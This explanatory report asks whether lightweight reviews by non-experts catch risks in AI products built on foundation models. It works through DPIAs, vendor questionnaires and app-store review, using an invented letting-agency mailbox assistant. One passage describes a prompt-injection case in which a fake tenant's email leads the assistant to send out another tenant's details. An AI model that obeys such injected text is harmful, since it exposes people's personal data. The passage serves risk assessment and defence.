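# Can lightweight non-expert reviews catch real risks in AI products built on foundation models?

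## What is a lightweight review, and what would it mean for one to catch a risk?

A lightweight review is a check on a software product that takes hours or a few days and relies on a form, the vendor's documents and perhaps a short trial. The reviewer does not see the product's code or pay for specialist testing. Small organisations use these reviews because they employ nobody who could do a more thorough one. The reviewer is usually an office manager or a partner with no training in AI, security or data protection.

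Many products that now go through these reviews run on a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model, such as a language model, that one company trains and many others build on. These products are harder to review because an important part belongs to a company with which the buyer has no contract, and because the ordinary text they take in, such as emails and uploaded files, can change what they do.

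In an invented example, a twelve-person letting agency that manages rented homes for landlords wants to buy an AI assistant for its shared mailbox. The assistant reads tenants' messages, looks up tenancy records (rent, arrears, phone numbers), drafts replies and can send them. Nobody at the agency writes software, and the office manager has an afternoon to decide whether to buy it.

### How the product is put together

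*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) defines the AI supply chain as the network of organisations that contribute to developing and deploying AI. One organisation is upstream of another if it supplies something the other materially needs. Chip makers are far upstream, followed by cloud companies and data suppliers, firms that train models, firms that build applications, and finally the businesses and people who use those applications.

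The letting agency has to think about four kinds of company, including itself. The model provider runs the language model and sells access to it. The vendor builds the assistant, which includes the screens, the code that fetches a tenancy record, and the standing instructions (the "system prompt") sent to the model with each email. Other suppliers host the vendor's servers, run the agency's email, or search and filter text. The agency is the deployer, the organisation that puts the product to use.

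Suppose a tenant writes to say that the boiler has failed. The vendor's software picks up the email, fetches that tenant's record, joins both to the standing instructions and sends the bundle to the model provider's computers. A draft comes back. The software shows the draft to a member of staff or, if someone has switched on automatic sending, mails it straight out. Each company along that route has its own view of the product and its own controls:

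| Company | What it can usually see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The text that arrives with each request; the workings of its own model | The model, its safety filters, how long it keeps requests |
| Vendor | Its own code, instructions and logs; the model's output, but not its workings | The instructions, the choice of model, what the assistant may do without asking |
| Other suppliers | The data they store or carry | Their own service and its terms |
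| Letting agency | The screen, the replies, the contract, published documents | The settings on offer, which mailbox and records to connect, whether staff approve replies |

Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, make the general point that each party can typically see and control only the components it manages, and that usually nobody sees them all. They add that the components interact, so a fault can come from the combination even when every part works as its maker described. This matters for a review on paper because an office manager could collect honest assurances about the mailbox connection, the record lookup and the sending function, and still buy an assistant that goes wrong because it has all three. Neumann and Singh concede that examining the finished application as a whole avoids this problem, but say that it shows the examiner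 what happened without showing why.

The parties also differ in what they know. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), users know best how they will use the system, but may not know about limitations that arose earlier in the chain. The firms that adapt the model (here called vendors) are often smaller and less technically capable than the firms that trained it, so the letting agency's vendor may be a small company that cannot fully answer the agency's questions. Size also affects leverage. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) notes that large enterprise customers can exert real influence over model providers. A firm of twelve cannot.

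The office manager also can't look up the chain. Cen and colleagues used more than 13,000 public documents to map about 9,700 organisations, but public documents omit private deals, and the map is densest around the big model providers. A small company that sells software to letting agents is very unlikely to be on it, so the agency usually has to ask the vendor.

Three failures follow from this arrangement. In a prompt injection, someone places text where a language model will read it, and the model follows it as if it were an instruction from its user or owner. Someone posing as a tenant could email such text to get the assistant to send out another tenant's details. Data can also be retained or exposed, since every company in the chain may keep a copy of what tenants write, each for its own period, and any copy can leak. A model swap is any change to the model or its configuration while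 the product's name stays the same, so the assistant that the office manager tried in March may run on a different model by June.

### Three kinds of review and four documents

A data protection impact assessment, or DPIA, is the written risk assessment that EU and UK law requires before high-risk uses of personal data. In it, the organisation that will use the data describes its plans, the risks to the people concerned and how it will reduce those risks.

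The best-known British form is the *Sample DPIA template*, dated June 2018, from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the UK's data protection regulator. (The Information Commission took over the ICO's role and powers on 30 September 2026, according to *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026), a notice from DCMS, the responsible government department.) The template has seven steps, from explaining why the project needs a DPIA to signing it off, and doesn't mention AI. The letting agency would fill it in about itself. The ICO's *How do we do a DPIA?* lets each organisation decide who carries out the assessment and who signs it off. It recommends outside experts but doesn't require them. An organisation with a data protection officer must seek that officer's advice, and the regulator gets involved only if a high risk remains after the planned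 safeguards. In a firm of twelve with no such officer, one person can write and approve the whole document.

Deployers in the EU will soon have their own template for data protection impact assessments (DPIAs). The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, announced it in April 2026 in *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026). According to Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB Publish Template DPIA*, the consultation closed on 9 June, a final version will follow, and organisations can still use another format.

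In a vendor questionnaire, the buyer sends a fixed list of questions and the vendor answers them about its own product. The quality of the review therefore depends on what the vendor knows, what it is willing to write down, and whether the buyer can judge the answers.

The GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* is a widely used example. US state and local governments formed the coalition in 2023, and it has since grown to more than 600 public bodies. The vendor fills in a form made up of open text boxes. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) counts 23 of them, and reports that the coalition reviews the answers mainly for completeness and leaves each government to judge whether they are accurate or good enough. A private letting agency is outside the coalition but could borrow the questions.

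Texas Bar Practice's *AI Risk & Readiness Assessment* is a form headed "(Simple) AI Assessment for Law Firm Use". It is about as long as a form a letting agency might actually complete. The buyer answers yes, no or unknown to questions that are mostly about the vendor's promises and safeguards. The form has a line for the reviewer's name but doesn't provide for anyone outside the firm to check the answers. A total of 12 to 15 yeses suggests low risk, 8 to 11 moderate risk, and 7 or fewer high risk.

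The form has sixteen questions, but its scoring table doesn't cover a tool that gets a yes to all of them. Three of the questions ask whether the tool will do legal work, whether it will handle client data, and whether its output will go into court filings or client documents. A yes to any of these raises the stakes, yet it counts towards the low-risk score. A firm could answer no or unknown on prompt injection, the use of client data for training, deletion of data and recent security testing, answer yes to everything else, and score 12, which is "Low Risk". That tier does send the tool on to legal or procurement review, and the form includes a warning against relying on it alone.

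In app-store review, the company that runs the store checks each app before listing it and again when the developer updates it. The deployer does none of this work and relies on the listing. If the letting agency's assistant comes with an iPhone app, Apple's *App Review Guidelines* apply, which are more a rulebook for developers than a form. The developer submits the app with a description, a working demo account and live back-end services. Apple states that experts review every app and that it scans each one for malware. These reviewers are professionals, but they know nothing about the agency, its records or the settings it will choose.

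Apple revises the rules often. Digital Watch's *New guidelines by Apple curb how apps send user data* reports that in November 2025 Apple changed rule 5.1.2(i) to require developers to disclose when they share personal data with third-party AI and to get permission first. In autumn 2026, Apple announced rule 2.5.19, against apps that misrepresent themselves during review and change after approval, on its developer news page *Siri AI is now open to all developers*.

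The four documents have quite different gaps when set against the three failures:

| Document | Who fills it in | Prompt injection | Retained or exposed data | Model swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICO template | The deployer | Only a general question about security flaws | Storage, deletion, sharing and how long the data is kept | No question; a new DPIA if the deployer makes a significant change |
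| GovAI FactSheet | The vendor | No question | Frameworks and certificates, but no retention period | How often models change, and whether the user can stay on the current one |
| Texas Bar form | The buyer | One yes/no/unknown question | Training use, isolation, encryption, deletion | No question |
| Apple guidelines | The developer submits, Apple checks | General duty to have appropriate security | Permission before personal data goes to third-party AI | Ban on undisclosed features added after approval |

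A question on a form is only an opportunity to find something out, of course. Whether reviewers do find it out needs a measure.

### Detection, false alarms and false reassurance

A review flags a product when the reviewer rejects it, sets a condition or calls for a closer look. The detection rate is the share of products with a given fault that the review flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of products without that fault that it flags. Both rates apply to one fault at a time. The same form could be good at finding missing deletion terms and useless at finding prompt injection, and the letting agency would learn very little from an average across the two faults.

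Suppose reviewers assess 100 products, 20 of which have a certain fault. They flag 30% of the faulty products, which is 6, and miss the other 14. They also wrongly flag 10% of the 80 sound products, which is 8, and pass the other 72. The share of faulty products is therefore 20% before the review and about 16% (14 of 86) among the products that pass. Fewer than half of the flagged products (6 of 14) are faulty.

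In general, if p is the share of products with the fault, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then

share of passed products that are faulty = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

With a detection rate of 80% and the other numbers unchanged, only 4 of 76 passed products would be faulty, about 5%. If d equals f, reviewers flag faulty and sound products equally often, so the share of passed products that are faulty stays at p however many the review rejects. A high rejection rate is therefore poor evidence that a review works.

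False reassurance is the extra trust that a passed review creates in a product that still has the fault. In the calculation above, a pass should lower the buyer's estimate of the chance of a fault only from 20% to 16%, but people usually trust a signed-off form more than that. Suppose that without a review, all 100 buyers would have had a member of staff approve every outgoing email, and that those whose product passes now switch on automatic sending. Fourteen firms then have a faulty assistant sending mail unsupervised, where before there were none, even though the review detected six faults. How often buyers behave like this is a factual question, and the answer matters as much as the detection rate.

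Measuring a detection rate directly is laborious because researchers need a set of products whose faults they already know, because they planted them or tested thoroughly, and ordinary reviewers who examine the set without that knowledge. Most studies measure something easier as a proxy. Kuehnert and colleagues, for example, scored 39 completed FactSheets on a three-point scale for how much the vendor had disclosed. These scores are useful, but they don't measure whether a reviewer would catch a fault. A vendor can give a full answer that is wrong, and a blank box can prompt an alert buyer to ask the question that exposes the fault. The scorers were also researchers with expertise in AI governance and evaluation, who took on the job partly because procurement staff may lack the technical knowledge to assess vendors' claims. Their scores therefore probably overstate how much an office manager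 would learn from the same FactSheet.

The habit extends beyond procurement forms. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (2024) surveyed how researchers evaluate the guides and checklists meant to make AI development more responsible, and found that only four publications directly discussed claims about effectiveness. One of the four reported on a classroom case study and another on a series of pilot workshops. Researchers evaluate usability more often, but people can find a form clear and quick to complete without noticing anything wrong with the product.

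## What does a data protection impact assessment find when non-experts write it?

The DPIA is the only review that the law may require the letting agency to do. The limited evidence suggests that people without privacy training can name sensible risks when given a list of risk types to choose from. They are worse at deciding what to do about those risks, they rate their own plans more highly than experts do, and they can't find out facts that the vendor hasn't published.

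### When the law requires one

Under Article 35 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, the controller must do the assessment before it starts anything "likely to result in a high risk" to people, particularly if it involves new technology. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. For tenants' emails that is the agency, even though the vendor's software processes them. An assessment is always required for automated evaluation of people that leads to legal or similarly serious decisions about them, large-scale use of sensitive data such as health records, and large-scale monitoring of public places. The UK GDPR has the same rule, and neither law exempts small firms.

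If the assistant can send replies on its own, the letting agency would find it hard to defend skipping a DPIA, even though it could argue that a few hundred tenants aren't "large scale". A language model that reads the whole mailbox is new technology, and tenants write to their agents about illness, debt and divorce.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed other parts of data protection law but kept the duty to carry out a DPIA. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing each country's list of uses that need a DPIA with a single EU list.

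The EU's AI Act adds a separate assessment of effects on fundamental rights, but few small firms will have to do it. Article 27 covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and only when the deployer is a public body, a private firm providing a public service, or a firm using the system to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life or health insurance. An assistant that drafts replies to tenants is not covered, though it probably would be if the agency also used it to score applicants' creditworthiness. The UK has no equivalent requirement.

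### What goes into it

Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment to include at least a description of the processing, an assessment of whether it is necessary and proportionate, an assessment of the risks, and the measures planned against them. In the ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), about a chatbot made by the messaging company Snap, the regulator explained how it interprets each requirement.

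The office manager first describes how the agency will collect, use, share and store tenants' data, how long it will keep the data, who can see it, how many people it concerns and what those people would expect. The manager already knows some of this, such as which mailbox the assistant will read, but has to get the rest from the vendor, such as which company runs the model and how long the vendor keeps a copy. Any gap in this information is serious. In the ICO's view, Snap could not have assessed its risks without adequately considering how long it kept data.

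The manager next assesses necessity: whether the assistant would achieve its purpose and whether something less intrusive would work as well. If most of the emails are about boilers and deposits, standard replies might be enough. The manager also records the legal basis for using the data, how the agency will inform tenants, how it will ensure the vendor meets its obligations, and what protects the data if it goes abroad.

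Then the manager lists the risks to tenants, not to the agency, and rates the likelihood and severity of each. A grid combines the two ratings into low, medium or high. The ICO's sample template leaves the risk table empty, so prompt injection appears only if the manager thinks of it unaided.

For each risk, the manager then considers ways to reduce or remove it and rates the risk that remains. Having staff approve every reply would lower several risks at once, but it would take up some of the time the assistant was meant to save, and the law lets the agency weigh such drawbacks. Finally, someone signs the assessment. The agency must consult the regulator if the remaining risk is rated high, but not if it is rated medium, and in a small firm the person who chooses the rating may be the person who wants the product.

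None of this requires the agency to be right. The ICO relied on a High Court judgment about police facial recognition, which held that a controller must "exercise reasonable judgment based on reasonable enquiry and consideration". An office manager could make a careful, reasonable enquiry and still miss the fault.

### What people without privacy training write

Researchers have measured little about what data protection impact assessments (DPIAs) find when non-experts write them. Researchers often use the older and broader term privacy impact assessment (PIA); a DPIA is the version in EU and UK law. *Privacy impact assessments in the wild*, a 2024 scoping review by Iwaya and colleagues, covers 45 studies, only four of them quantitative.

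*PRIVY* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent experiment that comes close to the question. In it, 24 people who design or build consumer AI products, none of them privacy experts, had 40 minutes to assess one. Each received a short description of either an assistant that summarises online meetings or a social media feature that uses a phrase such as "friends in music groups" to work out who should see a post. Participants picked the three most important risks from a list of twelve types, explained how they might arise, and proposed countermeasures.

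Half of the participants used a template, a shared document with the list and some fixed prompts. The others used an interactive version in which GPT-4.1 generated possible uses and misuses of the product, an example of each type of risk, and questions to help them think of countermeasures.

Thirteen privacy experts then rated the 24 reports, which contained 72 risks, without knowing which version the writers had used. They scored their agreement with a series of statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree), where 3 means "slightly disagree" and 4 means "slightly agree".

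| Statement the experts rated | Template | With language-model help |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is relevant to the product | 4.06 | 5.09 |
| The risk could do significant harm | 4.49 | 5.46 |
| The plan is effective against the risk | 3.35 | 4.37 |
| The plan is a good starting point | 3.42 | 4.69 |
| The plan fits this product | 3.46 | 4.96 |
| The plan is practical | 3.42 | 4.42 |

For assessments written with the template, the experts slightly agreed on average that the risks were relevant but leaned towards disagreeing that the plans would work. Help from the language model raised every score by about a point or more.

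The writers were more positive about their plans than the experts were. Across both versions, they rated their plans as effective against 56 of the 72 risks (78%), while the experts' average rating for the same plans was 3.86, just short of "slightly agree". The writers also couldn't tell how well their tool served them. On a standard usability questionnaire scored out of 100, they gave the template 75.6 and the language-model version 76.0, although one group had produced clearly weaker assessments. Their confidence could plausibly give false reassurance.

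The experiment does not measure what share of the real risks people caught, though. Each writer was asked for only three risks, and the experts judged the risks that people named. Someone who named three relevant risks but missed the worst one could still score well on every line of the table. The closest the experts came to judging omissions was rating whether they could imagine writing a similar assessment themselves, and the language-model group did better on that too.

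The participants were also much better placed than an office manager. They build AI products for a living, and 19 of the 24 reported at least some knowledge of privacy. Even the weaker version gave them a list of AI privacy risks, where the ICO's template has a blank table. They could also propose redesigning the product, for instance to make it obvious to everyone in a meeting that an AI is recording, whereas the letting agency can change some settings, connect fewer records or decide not to use the product.

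The experiment leaves out the supply chain. The descriptions were a few sentences long and mentioned no vendor, contract or model provider, so nobody had to find out who keeps the data. Some participants raised the problem anyway. One said the hard part in real work was a third-party component that uses people's data without the product team knowing.

### What a language model adds, and what it misses

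An office manager without *Privy* can still paste a product description into a general chatbot and ask what the risks are. *PIA-Bench* (Zheng, Mai and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model leaves out when it does the whole assessment alone.

Researchers collected 499 assessments published by five US federal agencies and kept the 73 in which they could clearly separate the description of the system from the agency's analysis of its risks. They gave each description to five models and asked for up to ten risks and ten countermeasures. Another model, GPT-5.5, judged which answers matched the 451 passages about risks in the agencies' assessments.

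Two measures matter here. Recall is the share of the agency's risks that the model also named, so it works like a detection rate within one assessment. Precision is the share of the model's risks that match one of the agency's. The F1 score combines them, and is high only when both are:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose an agency documented six risks and a model lists ten, of which three match. Precision is 0.3, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.375.

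The best model, GPT-5.4 mini told to reason step by step, did about that well, with an F1 of 0.397 for risks, a precision of 0.44 and a recall of 0.42. (All three are averages over the documents, so the F1 differs slightly from what the averaged precision and recall would give.) The other four were small models that anyone can download: Qwen2.5 in two sizes, Llama-3.1-8B and a cut-down DeepSeek-R1. The lowest score was about 0.21. As a baseline, Zheng and colleagues compared each system's assessment with that of a different system picked at random, and got 0.18 because privacy assessments resemble one another.

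The models missed some kinds of risk far more often than others. Together they missed 30.5% of the risks about security breaches and unauthorised access, the most common topic, and 91.2% of the risks about people being unable to see, correct or challenge the data an organisation holds on them. If the same pattern held for the letting agency, a chatbot would probably warn that someone might break into the mailbox. It probably wouldn't mention that the assistant could wrongly tell a landlord that a tenant is in arrears, and that the tenant would have no way to find out or correct it.

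All five models are small, and the strongest ones on sale in late 2026 are far more capable, so 0.397 is not an upper limit. The test used the agencies' own assessments as the answer key, so a model lost marks for naming a real risk that the agency had overlooked. The systems were mostly for government casework, benefits and research data, so the scores are almost no guide to whether models would catch risks from prompt injection or model swaps. The test also made the task easier by giving the models a full official description of each system, which the letting agency would be unlikely to get.

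The two studies give reasonable support for using a language model to prompt ideas, but little for letting it write the assessment. Some of Lee and colleagues' participants reached the same view while using the tool. One wrote down ideas before looking at the suggestions, to avoid being steered by them, and another expected less experienced colleagues to accept whatever the model offered.

### Snap's five attempts

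Large companies with lawyers can also write poor DPIAs. Snap launched My AI, a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's models, for its paying subscribers on 27 February 2023 and for all UK users on 19 April. Snap dated its first DPIA 24 February, three days before the launch, and had written three more versions by 26 May. In October 2023 the ICO provisionally concluded that Snap had not met the legal minimum, and proposed to stop it using UK users' data for My AI until it had done the assessment properly.

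An outsider could see most of the gaps by reading the document. Snap hadn't clearly stated how long it kept each kind of data, how it used conversations for advertising, or what sensitive information users were likely to type in. It rated risks in a table, in single words and without reasons. The ICO called this "cursory", but the headings and ratings closely follow those in the ICO's own sample template. A small firm that gave the short answers the template's table is laid out for would produce a similar assessment.

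All four versions of Snap's assessment rated the remaining risk to users aged 13 to 17 as high and marked it "accepted". That rating should have led Snap to consult the regulator before launch, but Snap didn't. A senior executive later said in a witness statement that the team had in fact settled on medium, that the first version recorded this wrongly, and that nobody noticed the mistake in the next three. The ICO accepted the explanation. Snap described the process as rigorous, yet all four versions contained the same error in a rating that determined whether it had to consult the regulator.

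The first three versions of Snap's DPIA relied on a notice that told users not to share sensitive information with the chatbot. Snap then moved that instruction from the notice to a support page without recording why, although there was evidence that users were sharing such information. A DPIA is useful only as far as it matches the current product, and even Snap, which controlled the product, didn't keep the two consistent. The letting agency would have to keep its DPIA up to date with changes made by someone else.

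Snap's fifth version, dated 22 November 2023, satisfied the ICO. In it, Snap traced each kind of message step by step through its own systems, OpenAI's and those of Microsoft, which supplied the advertisements. It gave retention periods, such as 180 days for the technical data attached to each query. It gave reasons for its ratings of seven risks and said which other safeguards it had considered and rejected.

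None of the seven risks is prompt injection or a change of model, although unauthorised access to conversations could be stretched to cover an injection that exposes them. The ICO did not decide whether Snap's conclusions were correct. For example, it expressly took no position on Snap's reasoning that people would, if anything, be more cautious with My AI than with older online services. The ICO's approval means that Snap had properly considered the risks, which is a less demanding standard than having found them.

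This also took a formal investigation. Snap declined to share the DPIA when the ICO first asked for it informally. The letting agency's DPIA is unlikely to get that kind of scrutiny.

### What specialists found in Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is similar to the letting agency's assistant in that it answers questions and drafts text from an organisation's own emails and files. Several European governments have assessed it in depth, and their assessments can help show what expertise adds.

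In the Netherlands, SURF, the IT cooperative for education and research, assessed Microsoft 365 Copilot with the consultancy Privacy Company. A memo, SLM Rijk's *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2024), informed government IT chiefs of a data protection impact assessment by the justice ministry office that deals with large software vendors. The specialists found four high risks. According to the VO Council's *SURF advises against using Microsoft 365 Copilot for now* (2024), which went to Dutch secondary schools, SURF recommended that they hold off because of unclear data collection, incomplete replies when people asked to see their data, and wrong personal data in Copilot's answers.

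In *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist*, the trade news site PPC Land described a 217-page assessment. The assessors intercepted Copilot's network traffic, identified 208 types of telemetry event (automatic reports that software sends to its maker), and filed access requests to see what Microsoft would hand over.

An office manager could quite possibly have found the wrong personal data by asking Copilot about people they know. The harder part is remembering to doubt the answers. *Experts raise privacy concerns about Microsoft 365's AI assistant* (Erasmus Magazine, 2025) reported that SURF was worried users would trust such answers too much. Anyone can ask a company for their own data, usually for free, but an incomplete reply looks complete to someone who doesn't know what the company collected. Showing what is missing takes something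 like a record of the network traffic. The unclear data collection would have been the hardest problem for the office manager to find, because they would have copied Microsoft's description into the box for "describe the processing".

Even the regulator, the ICO (2024), relied on Microsoft's description of how Copilot works. Its draft DPIA for a pilot with about 30 users refers readers to Microsoft's product overview, privacy and security pages, and GDPR guide for the public sector. That is a sensible way to begin a small pilot, and the draft provides for a revision before any wider rollout.

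Their size also let the Dutch negotiate with Microsoft, which no form can make possible. In a letter to SLM, Microsoft committed to work on making its replies to access requests more usable and to publish more detailed categories of the data that Copilot generates, with typical retention periods, by 4 April 2025. By September 2025, Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025) listed two medium risks and nine low ones in place of the four high ones. The medium risks were inaccurate personal data and Microsoft's 18-month retention of pseudonymised technical data (data with names replaced by codes). SURF now allowed limited use, with restraint. In May 2026, Kimmijser's *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* (2026), written for Microsoft, reported that a further reassessment had left both medium risks and the advice unchanged.

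The specialists could not do all the work centrally, however. Privacy Company warned that the low risks are low only if each institution takes the recommended steps, which include blocking Copilot's access to the Bing search engine, writing a policy on AI use and checking the quality of what staff produce with it. IBD (2025), the information security service for Dutch municipalities, pointed out that Copilot won't treat sensitive documents as sensitive if an organisation hasn't labelled them and has been careless about who can open them.

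Non-experts have the advantage in the part of a DPIA that describes how the organisation handles its data. An outside consultant wouldn't know that the letting agency keeps tenants' medical letters in a folder that all twelve staff can open, but the office manager knows or can find out in an hour. A DPIA that found only this would still be worth an afternoon if it led the agency to lock the folder before connecting the assistant.

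To answer the remaining questions, a small firm has to rely on other organisations' assessments, and few suitable ones exist. The Danish government has also published a Copilot assessment, *Konsekvensanalyse vedrørende databeskyttelse* (Økonomistyrelsen and Statens It, 2026). It is 245 pages long, and its second version appeared less than three months after the first. Few organisations will do that much work for a mailbox assistant sold to letting agents. Kimmijser has called Copilot the only AI product in the Netherlands with a full DPIA. Microsoft has an interest in making that claim, but even if a handful of products have one, the letting agency's assistant is very unlikely to be among them.

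Microsoft's *Build Your Own Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2025) is a draft for public-sector customers, modelled on the Irish regulator's template, with illustrative answers that the customer adapts. It saves a great deal of work, and much of what it says about Copilot may well be accurate. But the customer signs the assessment and is legally responsible for it, even though Microsoft, which sells the product, wrote the description of how it handles data.

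## What do vendor questionnaires bring to light?

Much of what the office manager has to write in the DPIA is information only the vendor has, and a questionnaire is the usual way to ask for it. Studies of completed questionnaires suggest that buyers learn what a product is for and get some idea of how organised the vendor is. They learn much less about how well the product works or how it fails, and they can seldom check the answers.

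### From the buyer to the vendor and back

The fullest account of the process is *Trust, Because You Can't Verify* (Kelso, Soneji and colleagues, 2024), which draws on interviews with 13 senior technology and security staff at seven US universities. The universities usually considered security after a product's features and price. Staff then judged the product's risk mostly by the data it would hold. One interviewee described a lighter check for small products with no significant data, and a long questionnaire plus any audit reports the vendor had for the rest.

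EDUCAUSE, the US association for university IT, tells vendors in its *HECVAT FAQs for Corporations* that whoever knows the product best should answer the form, and that several people may need to fill in their own parts. *No Silver Bullet* (2025), a study of small Danish software firms, found that mainly large clients insist on questionnaires, and that suppliers spend considerable resources on forms that are similar but not identical. A vendor has little reason to do this much work for a customer with twelve staff, so the letting agency may get a standard pack of answers, or nothing.

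A university's security team reads the completed form and may discuss unclear answers with the vendor. One interviewee admitted that the team didn't have the staff to check every statement from every vendor. The team also reviews only the purchases it hears about, and individual departments were buying cloud software at $40 a month without telling the purchasing office. The agency's mailbox assistant is a similar purchase.

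A bad answer can end the sale, though this seems to be unusual. One university used five questions set by its state government, two of them about security, and refused to deal with any vendor that didn't answer yes to them all. RiskRecon and the Cyentia Institute's *State of Third-Party Risk Management 2020* (2020) surveyed 154 people who assess vendors for a living, about two-thirds in financial services. It found that 81% of their programmes passed at least three-quarters of vendors with no exceptions, although only 34% of respondents said they believed the answers.

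That pass rate limits how many faulty vendors the reviews can catch. If half of all vendors have a given fault and reviewers object to at most a quarter of vendors, the reviews can catch no more than half of the vendors with that fault, even if every objection is correct.

Buyers also have more power before they sign. In the Cyentia Institute's *2024 State of Third-Party Risk Management*, a survey with 112 responses, 49% of programmes could block a new vendor over security, but only 28% could end an existing contract. Only 4% of respondents were highly confident that questionnaire answers matched reality. RiskRecon, which ran both surveys, sells security ratings that compete with questionnaires, and it recruited many of the 2020 respondents at its own workshops. The surveys may therefore somewhat exaggerate doubts about questionnaires, but Kelso and colleagues, who had nothing to sell, heard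 similar doubts.

### Yes/no lists and open boxes

The FactSheet consists of open questions, whereas most security questionnaires are long lists of yes-or-no questions about controls, the rules and routines a company uses to protect its systems.

US universities use the Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit, or HECVAT. The current version, 4.1.6, has 321 questions, according to *What Is the HECVAT?*, a guide by the software company SaltyCloud. EDUCAUSE's *HECVAT FAQs for Higher Education* says reviewers in a hurry can read only the critical questions, which are marked with an asterisk. The letting agency would need permission to use the form, because EDUCAUSE offers it free only to colleges, universities and their vendors, according to its *Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit*.

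The agency could download the *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026), which the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, released in June. It has 320 questions, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026), and the framework behind it covers model providers and cloud companies as well as vendors and their customers. Someone therefore has to decide which questions apply to a mailbox assistant. Fitting a questionnaire to a particular supplier takes expertise, according to *Semantic Labeling for Third-Party Cybersecurity Risk Assessment* (2026), and the office manager doesn't have it.

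Non-experts can easily read, count and compare yes/no answers, but a yes can cover very different things. Cursive Technology (2025) completed a shorter, older HECVAT for its typing-analysis product and answered yes when asked whether it had a documented process for managing changes. When asked to summarize the process, it gave the title of its policies and procedures document. The answer may well be true, and a buyer could ask for the document, but the letting agency couldn't tell from the answer alone whether a vendor would announce a new model.

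Both questionnaires leave room for comments, which helps only if someone reads them. Software often scores these forms, and *Five Key Considerations for Avoiding Complacency in Third-Party Security Management and Monitoring*, from ISACA, the professional association for IT auditors, warns that automated scoring can't easily judge whether a comment is accurate or useful. Longer questionnaires don't seem to help either. Respondents to the 2020 survey distrusted the answers about equally, whatever the questionnaire's length.

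### What vendors wrote in 39 FactSheets

Open questions should get more information from a vendor that wants to explain itself. Kuehnert and colleagues tested this on the 39 FactSheets that vendors had sent to the GovAI Coalition by October 2025. Two researchers separately scored the answers on four topics, using a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit, and then settled their disagreements. A score of 1 meant little or no relevant information, and a score of 3 meant substantive disclosure.

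Vendors did best on the product's purpose and limits, with 16 of the 39 getting the top score. On training data, 22 got the lowest score, 10 the middle and 7 the top. Low-scoring answers included data "collected with proprietary methods" and "tens of thousands of images", with nothing about what the images showed. On governance, many vendors left boxes blank, gave broken links or wrote that the work was in progress.

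The FactSheet has a question about how the vendor measures performance and what the current results are, but 21 of the 39 vendors gave no results, and 18 of those only named a measure, such as accuracy. Some of the others gave a figure without describing the test behind it, for example "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". The letting agency couldn't tell from that whether the test included anything like a tenant's email, or what happened in the other 10% of cases. No vendor reported a test on public data, which an outsider might have repeated. Several gave business results instead, such as a 70 to 90 percent cut in the time it takes to write a report.

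The answers were therefore fullest on what the product is for, which the buyer least needed to ask because vendors usually explain it on their websites. Even full answers on training data and accuracy would have given the buyer little information about the three failures.

These vendors may have been more open than most. In practice, companies must complete a FactSheet to join the coalition, so the sample leaves out those that avoid disclosure altogether. The scoring also involved judgement, because Kuehnert and colleagues had to decide which FactSheet questions matched which parts of a rubric written for other documents.

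### Why vendors hold back

Kuehnert and colleagues also interviewed 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public bodies. The vendors mostly saw the FactSheet as advertising. The coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable registry, and one vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its entry. Some buyers also wanted something close to advertising. One, a city finance specialist, didn't care how the AI worked, only how it solved the problem.

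Vendors also worried about legal exposure and competitors. US public records laws let anyone request government documents, and one vendor warned that "what you're putting in could get right into your competitor's hands". Another would not describe its methods because "that's our edge". When a small company builds on someone else's model, its instructions for that model may be most of what it owns.

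Some vendors couldn't answer at all because they used a model such as GPT-4 through its provider's service and had no access to its training data or inner workings. Some of them wrote that they only integrate other companies' models.

A private buyer such as a letting agency avoids one of these problems. Public records laws don't apply to it, and it can offer to keep the answers confidential, so a vendor could be franker with it than with a city government. But the vendor would still want the sale and still couldn't see inside the model.

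Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the FactSheet works as the start of a conversation, not as an assessment. One vendor, for example, wrote that it managed bias through "a mandatory human review process". A reader learns almost nothing from that answer alone, but may learn a good deal by asking who does the reviewing, how often, and what they last corrected. A public-sector privacy specialist described a vendor that gave imperfect answers because it felt safe enough to try, and the two sides kept talking afterward. The paper advises the coalition not to certify products on their FactSheets alone, and recommends adding independent audits, trials and exchanges between buyers who have used the same product.

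This depends on the buyer knowing what to ask next. Some universities now get help from AI, and an August session from EDUCAUSE (2026) taught staff to use it to analyse HECVAT responses and draft follow-up questions. The office manager could do the same with a general chatbot. It should be good at spotting missing numbers and questions the vendor avoided, but it can't tell from the form alone whether a clear, confident answer is false.

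### What a weak answer is worth

Defenders of questionnaires often argue that even a poor answer is informative. One of Kelso and colleagues' interviewees doubted that a vendor who answered every question in two words had taken the form seriously, and felt somewhat better about one who gave detail. Another saw little value in questionnaires because "if they're going to lie to you, you have no way to detect".

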